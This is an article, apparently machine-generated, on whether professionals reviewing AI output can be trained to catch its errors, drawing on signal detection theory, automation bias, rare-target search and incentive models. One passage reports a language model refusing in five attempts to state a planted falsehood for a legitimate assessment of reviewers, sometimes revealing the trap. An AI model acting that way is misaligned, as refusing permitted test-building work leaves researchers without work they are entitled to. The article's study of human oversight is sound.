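# Can professionals be trained to catch errors from increasingly capable AI assistants?

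## What it means to catch an AI assistant's error

Professionals in many fields now approve work done by AI systems, such as a diagnosis, a flight path, or a change to a program. Their approval is useful only if they would notice when the system is wrong. Psychologists studied this problem in cockpit computers and warning systems well before language models existed, and much of the vocabulary still comes from that research. The problem has since become a concern in AI safety, where *scalable oversight* refers to methods meant to let people judge the work of AI systems more capable than themselves.

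The reviewer's task differs between jobs. A radiologist studies a mammogram on which software has outlined one suspicious patch. The patch may be harmless, and the software may have missed a tumour elsewhere. An airline crew sees an engine fire warning and can check it against other instruments. A programmer reviews an AI assistant's code change, which passes every test but removes a permission check that no test covers.

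An *omission error* is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when the radiologist passes over the unmarked tumour. A *commission error* is following the system's wrong advice despite available evidence against it, as when the crew shuts down a healthy engine while the other instruments read normal. The distinction is slightly less clear in code review, because the assistant's code is itself the advice. Merging the faulty change is probably closer to a commission error, because anyone who looked at the surrounding code would have seen that the check was missing.

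Researchers who study AI advice mostly use a broader pair of terms. *Overreliance* means accepting AI output that is wrong, and *underreliance* means rejecting output that is right. The older word for overreliance, in Parasuraman and Riley's work on automation, is "misuse". Both terms describe behaviour. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) distinguish this behaviour from trust, which is an attitude, since a person can distrust a system and still have to depend on it.

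Two further terms point to causes. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing other evidence. *Complacency* is checking an automated system less often than its real error rate warrants, so someone who rarely checks an excellent system may be behaving sensibly. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments up to that time, concluded that the two phenomena overlap and that attention is central to both. It found complacency where other tasks compete for the operator's attention, and it found both problems in experts as well as novices. It also concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. Training could still reduce the bias without preventing it.

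### The four outcomes of a review

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, both treat the overseer's job as a problem in signal detection, the branch of psychology that deals with judgments on noisy evidence. When a reviewer checks an AI's output, the signal is an error, and the reviewer either objects to the output or accepts it. The counts below are invented and describe a reviewer who sees 1,000 outputs.

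| | Reviewer objects | Reviewer accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output is wrong | 60 (error caught) | 40 (error missed) | 100 |
| Output is correct | 90 (correct output rejected) | 810 (correct output accepted) | 900 |

The *error rate*, the share of the assistant's outputs that are wrong before anyone reviews them, is 10% in this example. The *detection rate* is the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, which is 60 of 100, or 60%. The *false alarm rate* is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly rejects, which is 90 of 900, or 10%. The measure that matters most to the patient or the passenger is probably the number of *missed errors per thousand* outputs, which is 1,000 × error rate × (1 − detection rate), or 40.

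Neither rate measures skill by itself. Each output gives the reviewer some impression that something is off, stronger on average for wrong outputs than for correct ones, but with a good deal of overlap. *Discrimination*, written d′, is how well the reviewer can tell wrong outputs from right ones, whatever their readiness to object. In the standard model it is the distance between the two average impressions, in standard deviations. The *criterion* is how much evidence of error the reviewer requires before objecting. Both follow from the two rates:

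d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(detection rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. The reviewer in the table has a d′ of 0.25 + 1.28, about 1.5, and a criterion of about 0.5. A criterion of zero is neutral, and a positive one means the reviewer is reluctant to object. A reviewer who lowers the criterion catches more errors but also rejects more good work. The best setting depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does and how rare errors are. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) describes overreliance as demanding too much evidence of error for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion as demanding too little.

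Such a table is rarely available in real work, because nobody has a list of the errors that everyone missed. Researchers and trainers therefore use *seeded errors*, known mistakes that they place among real outputs. Peh and colleagues, who are developing a test of how well people work with AI, first instructed the model to state a falsehood for candidates to find. It refused in all five attempts, sometimes with an explanation that revealed the trap. They now use code to insert the errors after the model has replied.

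### When suspicion passes for skill

Suppose two training courses each raise the reviewer's detection rate from 60% to 80%.

| | Errors caught (of 100) | Correct outputs rejected (of 900) | False alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 90 | 10% | 1.5 |
| After course A | 80 | 90 | 10% | 2.1 |
| After course B | 80 | 220 | 24% | 1.5 |

A study that reported only caught errors would make the courses look equal. Course A made the reviewer better at telling wrong outputs from right ones. Course B only made the reviewer more willing to object, and the reviewer rejected 130 more correct outputs as a result. Course B is still well worth having if a missed error can kill someone and a needless objection takes a minute. But a manager could probably get the same result by telling reviewers to object more often, and neither approach would help a reviewer who is already as suspicious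 as the job allows.

Research on fake news has run into this problem. *Bad News* is an online game that teaches players common misinformation techniques. Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2020), in *Good News about Bad News*, tested 196 people on 18 fake headlines and found that players improved more than a control group at spotting the techniques. Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023), in *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, then had four teams repeat the study with more true tweets in the test. All four teams again found that the game lowered belief in false tweets, but it lowered belief in true tweets as much or nearly as much. A preregistered test with Indian headlines, *Re-examining the bad news game*, found no significant improvement in telling true headlines from false ones either, although an earlier Indian study by Iyengar and colleagues had found one.

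The same thing can happen with AI advice. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), 400 people attempted logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated quantities in images, first alone and then with advice from a language model. The researchers tried three ways of presenting the advice more cautiously, including a disclaimer and highlighting of uncertain passages. These reduced overreliance but generally did not make people better at following good advice and rejecting bad. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, takes this as evidence that friction can make people rely less on all advice without helping them tell good advice from bad. It also describes a study in which explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers.

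Using an assistant can also unintentionally change how much evidence people require before making a judgment. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people whether a particular theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some worked alone, and others saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Those who saw recommendations required less evidence to decide that the theme was present, but the two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or discrimination. Prior knowledge of the task was associated with better discrimination but did not prevent the shift. The participants were lay people solving word puzzles, so the study is weak evidence about how a radiologist would perform. But it shows that the kind of mistake people make can change without a noticeable change in their accuracy scores.

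Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 reported overreliance (accepting wrong AI output) as a separate measure and only 8 reported underreliance (rejecting correct output), though about 10 used newer paired measures that capture both. Twenty of the 22 recruited lay people or crowd workers. Peh and colleagues recommend placing true but surprising statements beside deliberately planted errors, and requiring candidates both to catch the errors and to leave the correct content alone.

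### The simulated-flight experiment

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people doing the same monitoring task with and without an automated aid. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on the project, gives the full method and results.

Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. Their most demanding job was using a joystick to keep a moving target lined up. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. There were 100 of these events over the eight flights. Half the students had only the map and gauges, while the other half also had a monitoring aid that announced the events and gave instructions for responding. The aid failed to announce 6 events, gave wrong instructions on another 6, and was right on the remaining 88. The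 experimenters warned the aided students that it could fail in both ways and told them that the map and gauges were always accurate.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | none given |
| Correct responses, of the 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
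| Correct responses, of all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The aided students missed 41% of the unannounced events, compared with 3% for students who never had an aid. They also followed 65% of the wrong instructions. Only one aided student followed none of the six wrong instructions, and 23% followed all of them.

In the 1999 article, students with the aid got, on average, 5 more events in 100 right over the whole task than students without it. They gained about 11 on the events where the aid was right and lost about 6 to its failures. The abstract reports that the unaided participants outperformed the aided ones, but that is true only of the events the aid failed to announce.

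As supervisors, however, the students added almost nothing. Always following the aid's advice would have scored 88, and the aided students averaged 88.67. They responded correctly to between 5 and 6 of the 12 events on which the aid failed, but incorrectly to about 5 of the events on which it was right.

On average, the students underestimated the aid's reliability, so an inflated opinion of it can't explain the average result. They guessed that it was about 81% reliable in announcing events and 82% reliable in its instructions, when the true figure for each was 94%. Students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions did make fewer errors, but the strongest correlations were with a sense of having handed the job over. Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). This evidence comes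 from 39 people who answered a questionnaire after the task, and some of them may have been rationalising their mistakes.

It is less clear whether the omission errors show complacency in the strict sense. Watching gauges takes attention, and a person with a mostly reliable aid might reasonably direct that attention elsewhere. If these students did this, there is no sign that it helped, since their joystick tracking was no better than the unaided group's. The commission errors are harder to excuse, because the screen that showed the wrong instruction also showed an instrument the students knew to be always accurate. Few people reviewing a diagnosis or a code change have anything so dependable to check against.

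These were students earning course credit, but trained pilots made a similar error in a simulator study described in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). The pilots received a false engine-fire message during the flight. Researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other indicators of a fire, but nearly all of them shut down an engine anyway. They then stated on a questionnaire that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

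### What "training" can mean

Those pilots could state the right rule but did not follow it, which is a reason to be careful with the word "training". People use it for at least three activities, and evidence that one of them works is not evidence that the others do.

*Instruction* means telling people that a system makes mistakes, what the mistakes look like and how to check for them. One form is *AI literacy training*, which teaches how AI systems work, how they fail and how to evaluate their output. The warning that Skitka's students received was also instruction. It plainly was not enough, although in a later experiment by the same group, a fuller explanation of the two kinds of error reduced commission errors. Instruction is inexpensive and may well change how suspicious people are, but whether it improves discrimination is less clear. Peh and colleagues point out that knowing that language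 models make things up is different from catching a fabrication in one's own work under time pressure.

*Practice with failures* has people work with an assistant that is sometimes wrong, often because errors were deliberately planted, and then shows them what they missed. They can then learn what the errors look like and how often they occur. The benefit presumably depends on how closely the practice errors resemble those at work.

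*Practice without the assistant* is meant to guard against *deskilling*, the loss of ability to do a task unaided after doing it with AI for a time. A radiologist who can no longer read a scan alone has little to compare the software's reading with. Aviation Today argues that a pilot who regularly switches the computer off to polish manual skills is also likely to monitor it better when it is on. That is plausible, but the simulated-flight experiment didn't test this, because the students who flew without the aid never went on to supervise it.

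## How detection changes as errors become rare

Trainers tend to judge a course by the share of errors people catch after taking it. That share also depends on how often the assistant is wrong, which the course cannot change. As the assistant improves, a reviewer whose skill stays the same should usually become less ready to object, and will then catch a smaller share of the remaining errors.

### Where to set the criterion

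Signal detection theory gives the best criterion for a reviewer who knows the error rate and what each kind of mistake costs. Call the error rate p. The reviewer looks at an output, gets some impression of it, and should object if accepting it would cost more on average than rejecting it:

chance that it is wrong × cost of a miss > chance that it is correct × cost of a false alarm

Before the reviewer looks, the odds that the output is wrong are p/(1 − p). By Bayes' rule, looking multiplies those odds by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more common this impression is among wrong outputs than among correct ones. Rearranging gives the likelihood ratio above which the reviewer should object:

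β = ((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

Suppose a reviewer feels uneasy ten times as often about faulty code changes as about sound ones. A change that makes the reviewer uneasy then has about a 71% chance of being faulty if the assistant is wrong 20% of the time, but only about a 9% chance if the assistant is wrong 1% of the time. If approving a faulty change is as bad as objecting to a sound one, the reviewer should object to the change at the 20% error rate and approve it at the 1% rate.

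In the standard model, the criterion c equals ln β / d′. The detection rate is then Φ(d′/2 − c) and the false alarm rate is Φ(−d′/2 − c), where Φ is the inverse of z and converts a position on the normal curve into a proportion. The table shows these rates for a reviewer with a d′ of 2, somewhat better than the reviewer in the earlier examples.

| Error rate | Best detection rate, equal costs | Missed errors per thousand | Best detection rate, a miss costs 20 times as much | Missed errors per thousand |
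|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 62% | 76 | 96% | 7 |
| 10% | 46% | 54 | 92% | 8 |
| 5% | 32% | 34 | 85% | 8 |
| 1% | 10% | 9 | 58% | 4 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row, but if misses and false alarms count equally, the best detection rate still falls from 62% to 10%. At a 1% error rate, a reviewer who still caught 62% of the errors would reject about 45 correct outputs in every thousand to catch 6 wrong ones. A manager who saw only the fall in detection might wrongly conclude that the staff had become lazy or lost their skill.

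The best detection rate depends heavily on how much more harmful a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss is 20 times as harmful, the best rate at a 1% error rate goes back up to 58%, and for a missed tumour 20 is probably too low. Rarity still lowers detection, though. With the same weighting, the same reviewer should have caught 96% of errors when the assistant was wrong 20% of the time.

In the right-hand column, the number of missed errors barely changes as the error rate falls from 20% to 5%. The assistant makes a quarter as many mistakes, but nearly all the benefit comes from fewer needless objections, which fall from about 340 to about 160 per thousand outputs. That is the best use of the improvement given those costs, but a patient who heard that the software had become four times as accurate would probably expect fewer missed errors.

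All of this assumes that reviewers know the error rate, weigh costs as their employer or patient would, and check every output equally carefully, but any of these assumptions may be false. A reviewer who gets complaints about every delay and rarely hears about a miss has reason to demand more evidence before flagging an error than the patient would want. Drawing on earlier work on automation, Peh and colleagues hold that trust should match a system's actual reliability in the situation at hand. By that standard, some decline in suspicion is correct as errors become rarer, so a lower detection rate alone doesn't establish complacency.

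### Rare targets in visual search

Psychologists have tested the effect of rarity most directly in visual search, where people look for a target among similar objects and the experimenter controls how often one is present. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search for a target that appeared in 50%, 10% or 1% of displays. People missed 7% of the targets at the highest frequency, 16% at the middle one and 30% at the lowest, according to the summary in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, which also lists many replications. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. Radiologists had seen signs of it before 2005 in two clinical studies, which found lower detection rates for blood clots in the lung and for wrist fractures when those conditions were less common among the cases.

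The effect continues at rates far below 1%. Mitroff and Biggs's *The ultra-rare-item effect* analysed millions of searches from a luggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Thirty of the items each appeared in less than 0.15% of bags. Players found those only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared in more than 1% of bags, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The players were not professionals and nobody's safety was at stake. But the result matters for AI review because it concerns how rare each type of target is. An assistant might be wrong fairly often overall and still make one kind of mistake so rarely that reviewers almost never catch it.

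In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 mammograms with known outcomes, half of them showing cancer, into the normal screening workload of 14 radiologists at a large hospital. They spread the cases over nine months, so cancer prevalence rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where prevalence was 50%.

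| | Screening clinic (about 1% cancers) | Laboratory (50% cancers) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases recalled | 20% | 27% |

In the clinic, the radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of those 15, so at least those seven were visible. The difference in false alarms was not statistically significant, but it was in the direction a stricter criterion would produce.

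These rates correspond to a d′ of about 1.4 and a criterion of roughly 0.2 in the clinic, compared with about 1.8 and −0.3 in the laboratory. Taken at face value, the radiologists in the clinic were both more reluctant to flag a possible cancer and somewhat worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue, so a change of criterion alone doesn't explain the rates. But the drop in d′ could easily be noise, because there were so few cancers and many readers' results were pooled. An earlier laboratory study by Gur and colleagues found that prevalence did not affect readers' discrimination, and a later analysis of their data found a shift in confidence that would fit a change of criterion.

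The radiologists' criterion also moved by only about half a unit, much less than the formula would suggest. If they had weighed the costs identically in both settings, the best shift for a reader with a d′ of about 1.6 would have been nearly 3 units. The study therefore isn't evidence that radiologists overreact to rarity. They may have given much more weight to a missed cancer in the clinic, where the patients appeared to be real. Evans and colleagues suggest that conservatism about rare events is sensible in most of life, and that screening may be an exception.

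The two settings differed in more than prevalence. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in a study and read 100 cases in about three hours. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should, if anything, have been higher in the clinic. That seems right, but readers may still pay closer attention in a study because they know someone will mark their answers.

### How rarity leads to misses

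*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes three mechanisms that could produce these misses. People may stop searching sooner, they may look straight at the target but demand more evidence before calling it one, or their attention may be drawn less strongly to objects that share the target's features. Only the second is a change of criterion in the sense used in the derivation. Stopping early is a loss of effort, which would lower discrimination because the person has gathered less information.

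Becker and colleagues describe an experiment that helps separate these explanations. Instead of asking whether a target was present, Taylor and colleagues asked people to pick the item that most resembled it. The low-prevalence effect disappeared, and when there was a target, people frequently picked it. This method wouldn't work for airport screening, because every harmless bag would produce a suspect item. Gillies and Kosovicheva therefore added a second question, whether the chosen item really was a target, and the low-prevalence effect came back. Evidently, people could still find the best candidate but often dismissed it. However, the question about resemblance may also have forced them to search the whole display, so the experiment doesn't rule out early stopping.

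People may not set their criterion by a calculation like the one above. *False feedback increases detection of low-prevalence targets in visual search* proposes a simpler rule, in which people try to make about as many false alarms as misses. This gives a neutral criterion when half the displays contain a target and a strict one when few do. For the reviewer with a d′ of 2, the rule would produce a detection rate of about 71% at a 20% error rate and 32% at a 1% error rate. This decline is less steep than under the criterion that is best when misses and false alarms are equally bad. But the rule doesn't account for how much a miss matters, so it is a poor policy for cancer detection or aviation.

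Simple attempts to make people search more thoroughly have mostly failed. Becker and colleagues list several, including showing people which parts of the display they hadn't yet looked at, splitting the display in two, and making them wait before answering. Filming people improved their overall detection but didn't reduce the effect of rarity. Retraining people with frequent targets has worked better, but *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting extra targets also nearly tripled false alarms in one experiment with simulated breast screening.

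When errors are rare, adding reviewers gives less protection than expected because rarity makes all of them more likely to miss an error. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed experiments in which students classified white blood cells as cancerous or not. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones. A majority vote amplifies the more common judgment, which usually makes it more accurate than an individual. Here, most judgments of cancerous cells were wrong, so majority votes in groups of seven missed more of them than individuals did. Safety checks don't usually require a majority, however. Letting any one reviewer stop the work would catch more errors but cause more false alarms.

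A second study by Epping and colleagues, on a medical image-labelling platform, also suggests that people have useful information that their yes-or-no answers leave out. Some workers gave a probability that each cell was cancerous instead of a label. The researchers then corrected these probabilities statistically, using cells whose true status they knew, which substantially improved the classification. An organisation could do something similar with reviewers' doubts about AI output if it had enough cases with known answers.

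Rarity can also make people less strict. Levari and colleagues (2018) found that as clear examples became rarer, participants began to count ambiguous dots as blue, ambiguous faces as threatening and ambiguous research proposals as unethical. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) examines whether feedback could explain why rarity makes people stricter in some tasks and looser in others. Feedback can't be the full explanation, because Epping's students received none during the main trials and still missed more of the rare cells, although they had been told how rare the cells were. In code review, a reviewer who rarely sees a real bug might similarly begin to object to harmless matters of style.

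### Monitoring automation that seldom fails

A pilot supervising cockpit automation has a somewhat different job from a radiologist. A failure may be obvious on the right gauge, so the pilot's main difficulty is checking that gauge at the right time.

*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, published in 1993 by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, describes what became the standard experiment on this. Participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while automation handled engine malfunctions. When the automation failed to handle one, they had to notice and step in. For some participants, the automation consistently handled either 14 of every 16 malfunctions or 9 of every 16. For others, it alternated between those two levels every ten minutes.

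| Condition | Automation failures detected |
|---|---|
| Several tasks, constant reliability | 33% |
| Several tasks, varying reliability | 82% |
| Monitoring only | about 97% |

The automation was about as reliable on average in both conditions, so rarity cannot explain the gap between 33% and 82%, although people often cite the gap as evidence that reliable automation makes its supervisors complacent. The conditions differed in whether the automation's reliability changed. The participants with constant automation had apparently formed an expectation early on and had little reason to revise it. The 97% shows that people could recognise the failures when they had nothing else to do. The derivation above is therefore a poor explanation of this experiment, because a person who isn't looking at the gauge has no evidence to compare with any criterion.

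Other experiments did vary how often the automation failed. May, Molloy and Parasuraman found that people detected a smaller share of failures as reliability rose. Molloy and Parasuraman then had the automation fail only once in a session, which is closer to working life, and people were less likely to notice the failure if it came late in the session than early. Bagheri and Jamieson repeated the 1993 experiment a decade later, recording eye movements, and again found poor detection when reliability was constantly high. The original result is therefore less likely to be due to chance, although both studies used much the same laboratory task.

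Thackray and Touchstone did not find the effect. In 1989 they had people watch a simulated air traffic display for two hours, with or without an aid that pointed out aircraft on course to collide. The aid failed once early and once late, and people using it detected those conflicts about as well as people without it. The participants had no competing task, so this fits the 97% in the later experiment. But with only two failures per person, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

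So competing work seems to matter at least as much as rarity, which fits the emphasis on attention in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. In *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000), a computer model built from simple learning units reproduced the drop in monitoring, the benefit of varying reliability, and the effect of task complexity. If a model like that is right, people could gradually become complacent without deciding to slack off, by learning accurately that a gauge is rarely worth checking.

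*The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025), an air traffic simulation, shows how an aid can steer people's attention. Participants had an aid that highlighted aircraft at risk of conflict and a more advanced form of automation. They were worse at noticing that the advanced automation had failed when the highlighting failed too, which suggests that they used the highlighting to decide where to look. A code-review tool that marks "risky" lines could have the same weakness, since reviewers would look least closely at unmarked lines, even if one contained a mistake.

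As with Skitka's students, it is hard to say how much of this decline is a mistake. A researcher would need to know how often people should have checked before calling it complacency, and most of these experiments measured only how many failures people caught.

### Experiments that vary an AI system's accuracy

Few studies of modern AI have varied the error rate and measured the share of errors that people caught. Recent experiments mostly measure related effects, such as how people's opinion of an assistant changes when they see it fail.

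In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. The tool failed on one, three or five of them. Participants could then bid for the chance to use it on further diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

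People clearly noticed the difference and adjusted their bids in the right direction. If the tool had kept succeeding at the rates they had seen, a chance to use it would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents. The bids fell by 6 cents while that value fell by 20. Participants had to write their own prompts in the bidding phase, so they may have had good reason to expect different results. Still, the small drop in bids is a reason not to assume that reviewers know a tool's error rate accurately, even after an orderly demonstration and a summary of the results. Anthis and colleagues measured willingness to use the tool, not the ability to catch its errors.

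In a much larger experiment, reported in *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had extracted from companies' greenhouse gas reports, and to accept each one or flag it as incorrect. They conclude that who does the reviewing matters more than how the AI performs, and that people's existing attitudes to AI best predicted whether they found errors. However, the quality of the AI's suggestions differed between groups only in the first three instances, so the experiment tested the effect of first impressions and not how people review after an assistant has been right for six months.

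Research on face matching, the task of a passport officer, is more relevant to the question. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* notes that most experiments use equal numbers of matching and mismatching faces, although false documents are rare at a real border. Earlier studies without AI disagreed about whether rare mismatches are harder to detect, but several found that people shifted their criterion for calling a pair a mismatch. The new study gave participants AI advice and again found that the frequency of mismatches biased their responses without affecting their overall performance. Participants also often failed to dismiss the AI's wrong predictions. These results are roughly what the theory predicts for reviewers whose skill stays the same, but the researchers varied the frequency of mismatches, not the frequency of the AI's mistakes.

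Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes a study whose researchers want evaluations to test how people respond to good, mediocre and poor AI performance. That seems a sensible minimum. It would also help if the "good" condition resembled the systems professionals use, because laboratory error rates of 10% to 50% are far from those of some of these systems. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a systematic review of software that reads screening mammograms, pooled retrospective studies published between 2019 and 2022. Depending on the threshold at which the software flagged a case, false negatives ranged from 0.02% to 0.12% and false positives from 72% down to 11%. A radiologist using such software would see false flags all day but might go months without seeing a cancer it had missed.

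A single error rate would describe that job badly, because the radiologist could become very practised at dismissing false flags but get almost no practice at spotting omissions. At one error in a thousand, a miss would have to be about 200 times as harmful as a false alarm, instead of 20 times, to bring the best detection rate for a reviewer with a d′ of 2 back to 58%.

### Why a lower detection rate can still mean less harm

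The people affected by the work care about the errors that get through, and the number of these can fall even when the detection rate falls too. If a hospital switches to a much better assistant, its reviewers may become far less likely to catch a given error, but fewer errors will get through if the new assistant makes few enough of them.

| Per thousand outputs | Old assistant | New assistant |
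|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 20% | 1% |
| Detection rate | 80% | 30% |
| Errors caught | 160 | 3 |
| Missed errors | 40 | 7 |

The detection rate has fallen by more than half, but the number of missed errors has fallen by more than four fifths. Once the new assistant's error rate is below 4%, reviewers could approve everything unread and still let through fewer errors than before. Keeping the old assistant because it kept the staff alert would mean 33 more missed errors per thousand.

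A smaller improvement in the AI can increase the number of missed errors. If the error rate only halves, to 10%, and the detection rate drops to 50%, missed errors rise from 40 to 50 per thousand. A similar reversal reportedly happened in an experiment described in Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, which Collins (2024) quotes in *Human-AI collaboration*. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters judge 44 job applications, some with a good AI, some with a worse one and some with none. According to the book, recruiters with the good AI took less care and made worse decisions than the others. This is a single experiment reported second-hand, and recruiters judging mathematical ability from a résumé have little to check an AI against. But it is a reason to measure how well professionals and the AI perform together after an upgrade, rather than assume they have improved.

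Counting errors also treats them as equally serious. With the figures in the table, the new assistant does less total harm only if its missed errors are, on average, less than about six times as harmful as the old one's. The average could be higher than that if the improvement removes mostly trivial mistakes. An assistant that no longer misspells drug names but still occasionally overlooks a drug interaction has a much lower error rate but may be nearly as dangerous.

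People give more work to a better assistant, which can offset its lower rate of missed errors. If the hospital sends it six times as many cases, missed errors rise from 40 to 42 for every thousand cases the old assistant would have handled. Whether that is bad depends on what would otherwise have happened to the extra cases. The extra errors may be worth accepting if patients would have waited months for a human reading, but they have no offsetting benefit if nobody needed the scans.

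In some jobs, too, people deliberately create the errors that reviewers are meant to catch. A smuggler who learns that screeners overlook a rare type of weapon has a reason to use it. A low detection rate can therefore raise the number of errors, which makes the past error rate a poor guide to how suspicious a reviewer should be.

Finally, an assistant can get worse after its reviewers have relaxed. If the new assistant's error rate returned to 20%, say after a faulty update, and the detection rate stayed at 30%, the reviewers would miss 140 errors per thousand, three and a half times as many as with the old assistant. People adjust eventually, but two recent studies suggest the adjustment can be slow or incomplete. In *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, 60 people used an aid that began at 75% or 90% reliability and then,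 in some conditions, lost 5 or 10 percentage points without warning. They were less likely to report the small losses when the aid had started at 90%.

*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) found that people's performance dropped sharply when the quality of an AI's advice fell partway through a task, and then only partly recovered. In a separate art task from the same work, the people who did best when the AI was misleading tended to do worse when it was correct (a correlation of −0.42). So some people who look resilient to a bad assistant may just distrust every assistant. Their distrust would help after a faulty update but hurt their performance the rest of the time.

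## Why people check less when the assistant is usually right

The formula for the best criterion assumed that a reviewer examines every output equally carefully. But examining outputs takes time, and the reviewer catches fewer errors in that time as the assistant's errors become rarer. Even a diligent reviewer who judges the assistant's reliability correctly can therefore reasonably check somewhat less.

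### When a check is worth its cost

A check pays if the harm it prevents, on average, is greater than its cost:

error rate × chance of catching the error × loss avoided > cost of the check

Suppose a check takes $2 of a reviewer's time and has a 60% chance of catching an error that would cost $500. Checking a wrong output then saves $300 on average, so checks pay for themselves only if more than about one output in 150 is wrong. A thousand checks cost $2,000 and save $15,000 if one output in 20 is wrong, but only $300 if one in 1,000 is.

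This simple version leaves out the cost of needless objections. If the reviewer also rejects 2% of correct outputs, and each of those rejections costs $20, the threshold rises to about one error in 125. The simple version also leaves out what the employer learns about the assistant from checking. An employer who stopped all checks when the error rate was below the threshold might not notice if a faulty update made the assistant worse, so a few random checks are probably worth keeping even when they cost more than they save.

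The answer also depends on whose losses are counted. In this invented example, the reviewer spends time and effort on the check, but a missed error mostly harms other people.

| Whose loss | Loss from a missed error | A $2 check pays above |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer (an awkward meeting) | $20 | 1 error in 6 |
| Employer | $500 | 1 error in 150 |
| Patient | $50,000 | 1 error in 15,000 |

Whether a reviewer who skips checks is complacent depends partly on whose losses count in deciding how much checking is warranted. If the assistant is wrong once in 100,000 outputs, skipping the check saves effort and is sensible by the standards of the reviewer, the employer and the patient. If it is wrong once in 1,000, the reviewer and the employer would still rather skip the check, but the patient is worse off. If it is wrong once in 100, skipping the check suits only the reviewer, because it costs the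 employer money and exposes the patient to a serious risk.

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, derive a related rule for someone who can either accept an AI's answer or work out their own. The person does best to accept if

AI's accuracy ≥ own accuracy − cost of effort / (reward for a right answer + penalty for a wrong one)

If the effort costs $1 and the reward and penalty are $10 each, the last term is 5 percentage points. Someone who would be right 90% of the time alone should then accept the answers of an AI that is right 86% of the time, even knowing that the AI is less accurate. Holstein and colleagues conclude that the remedy is to change the incentives rather than train people. That seems too strong, because training can change the other terms. A course that halved the time a check takes would move the employer's threshold from one error in 150 to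 one in 300. But a course that only taught reviewers the assistant's true error rate would not help those who already knew it.

Many reviewers don't know how capable their assistant is. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models how workers' mistaken beliefs about an AI's capability affect their effort, and therefore whether a better AI leads to better joint results. People who overestimate the assistant will check too little even by their own standards, and accurate information about its capability should help them.

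### Why vigilance becomes more expensive

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argued in *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025) that as AI improves, it gets harder for employers to use pay to make reviewers careful. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises their findings, and *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) generalises the mathematics.

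In Yin and colleagues' version, the employer can't see how carefully the reviewer checks. It can see only whether the finished output is correct, so it pays a bonus for each correct one. A reviewer who approves everything unread still earns the bonus whenever the AI is right. Checking earns the reviewer something extra only when the AI is wrong *and* the reviewer catches the error. To make checking worthwhile, the bonus must therefore satisfy

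error rate × chance of catching the error × bonus ≥ cost of the check

With the same $2 check and 60% chance of success, the required bonus rises tenfold each time the error rate falls tenfold.

| Error rate | Bonus needed per correct output | What a check saves the employer, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $33 | $30 |
| 1% | $333 | $3 |
| 0.1% | $3,333 | $0.30 |

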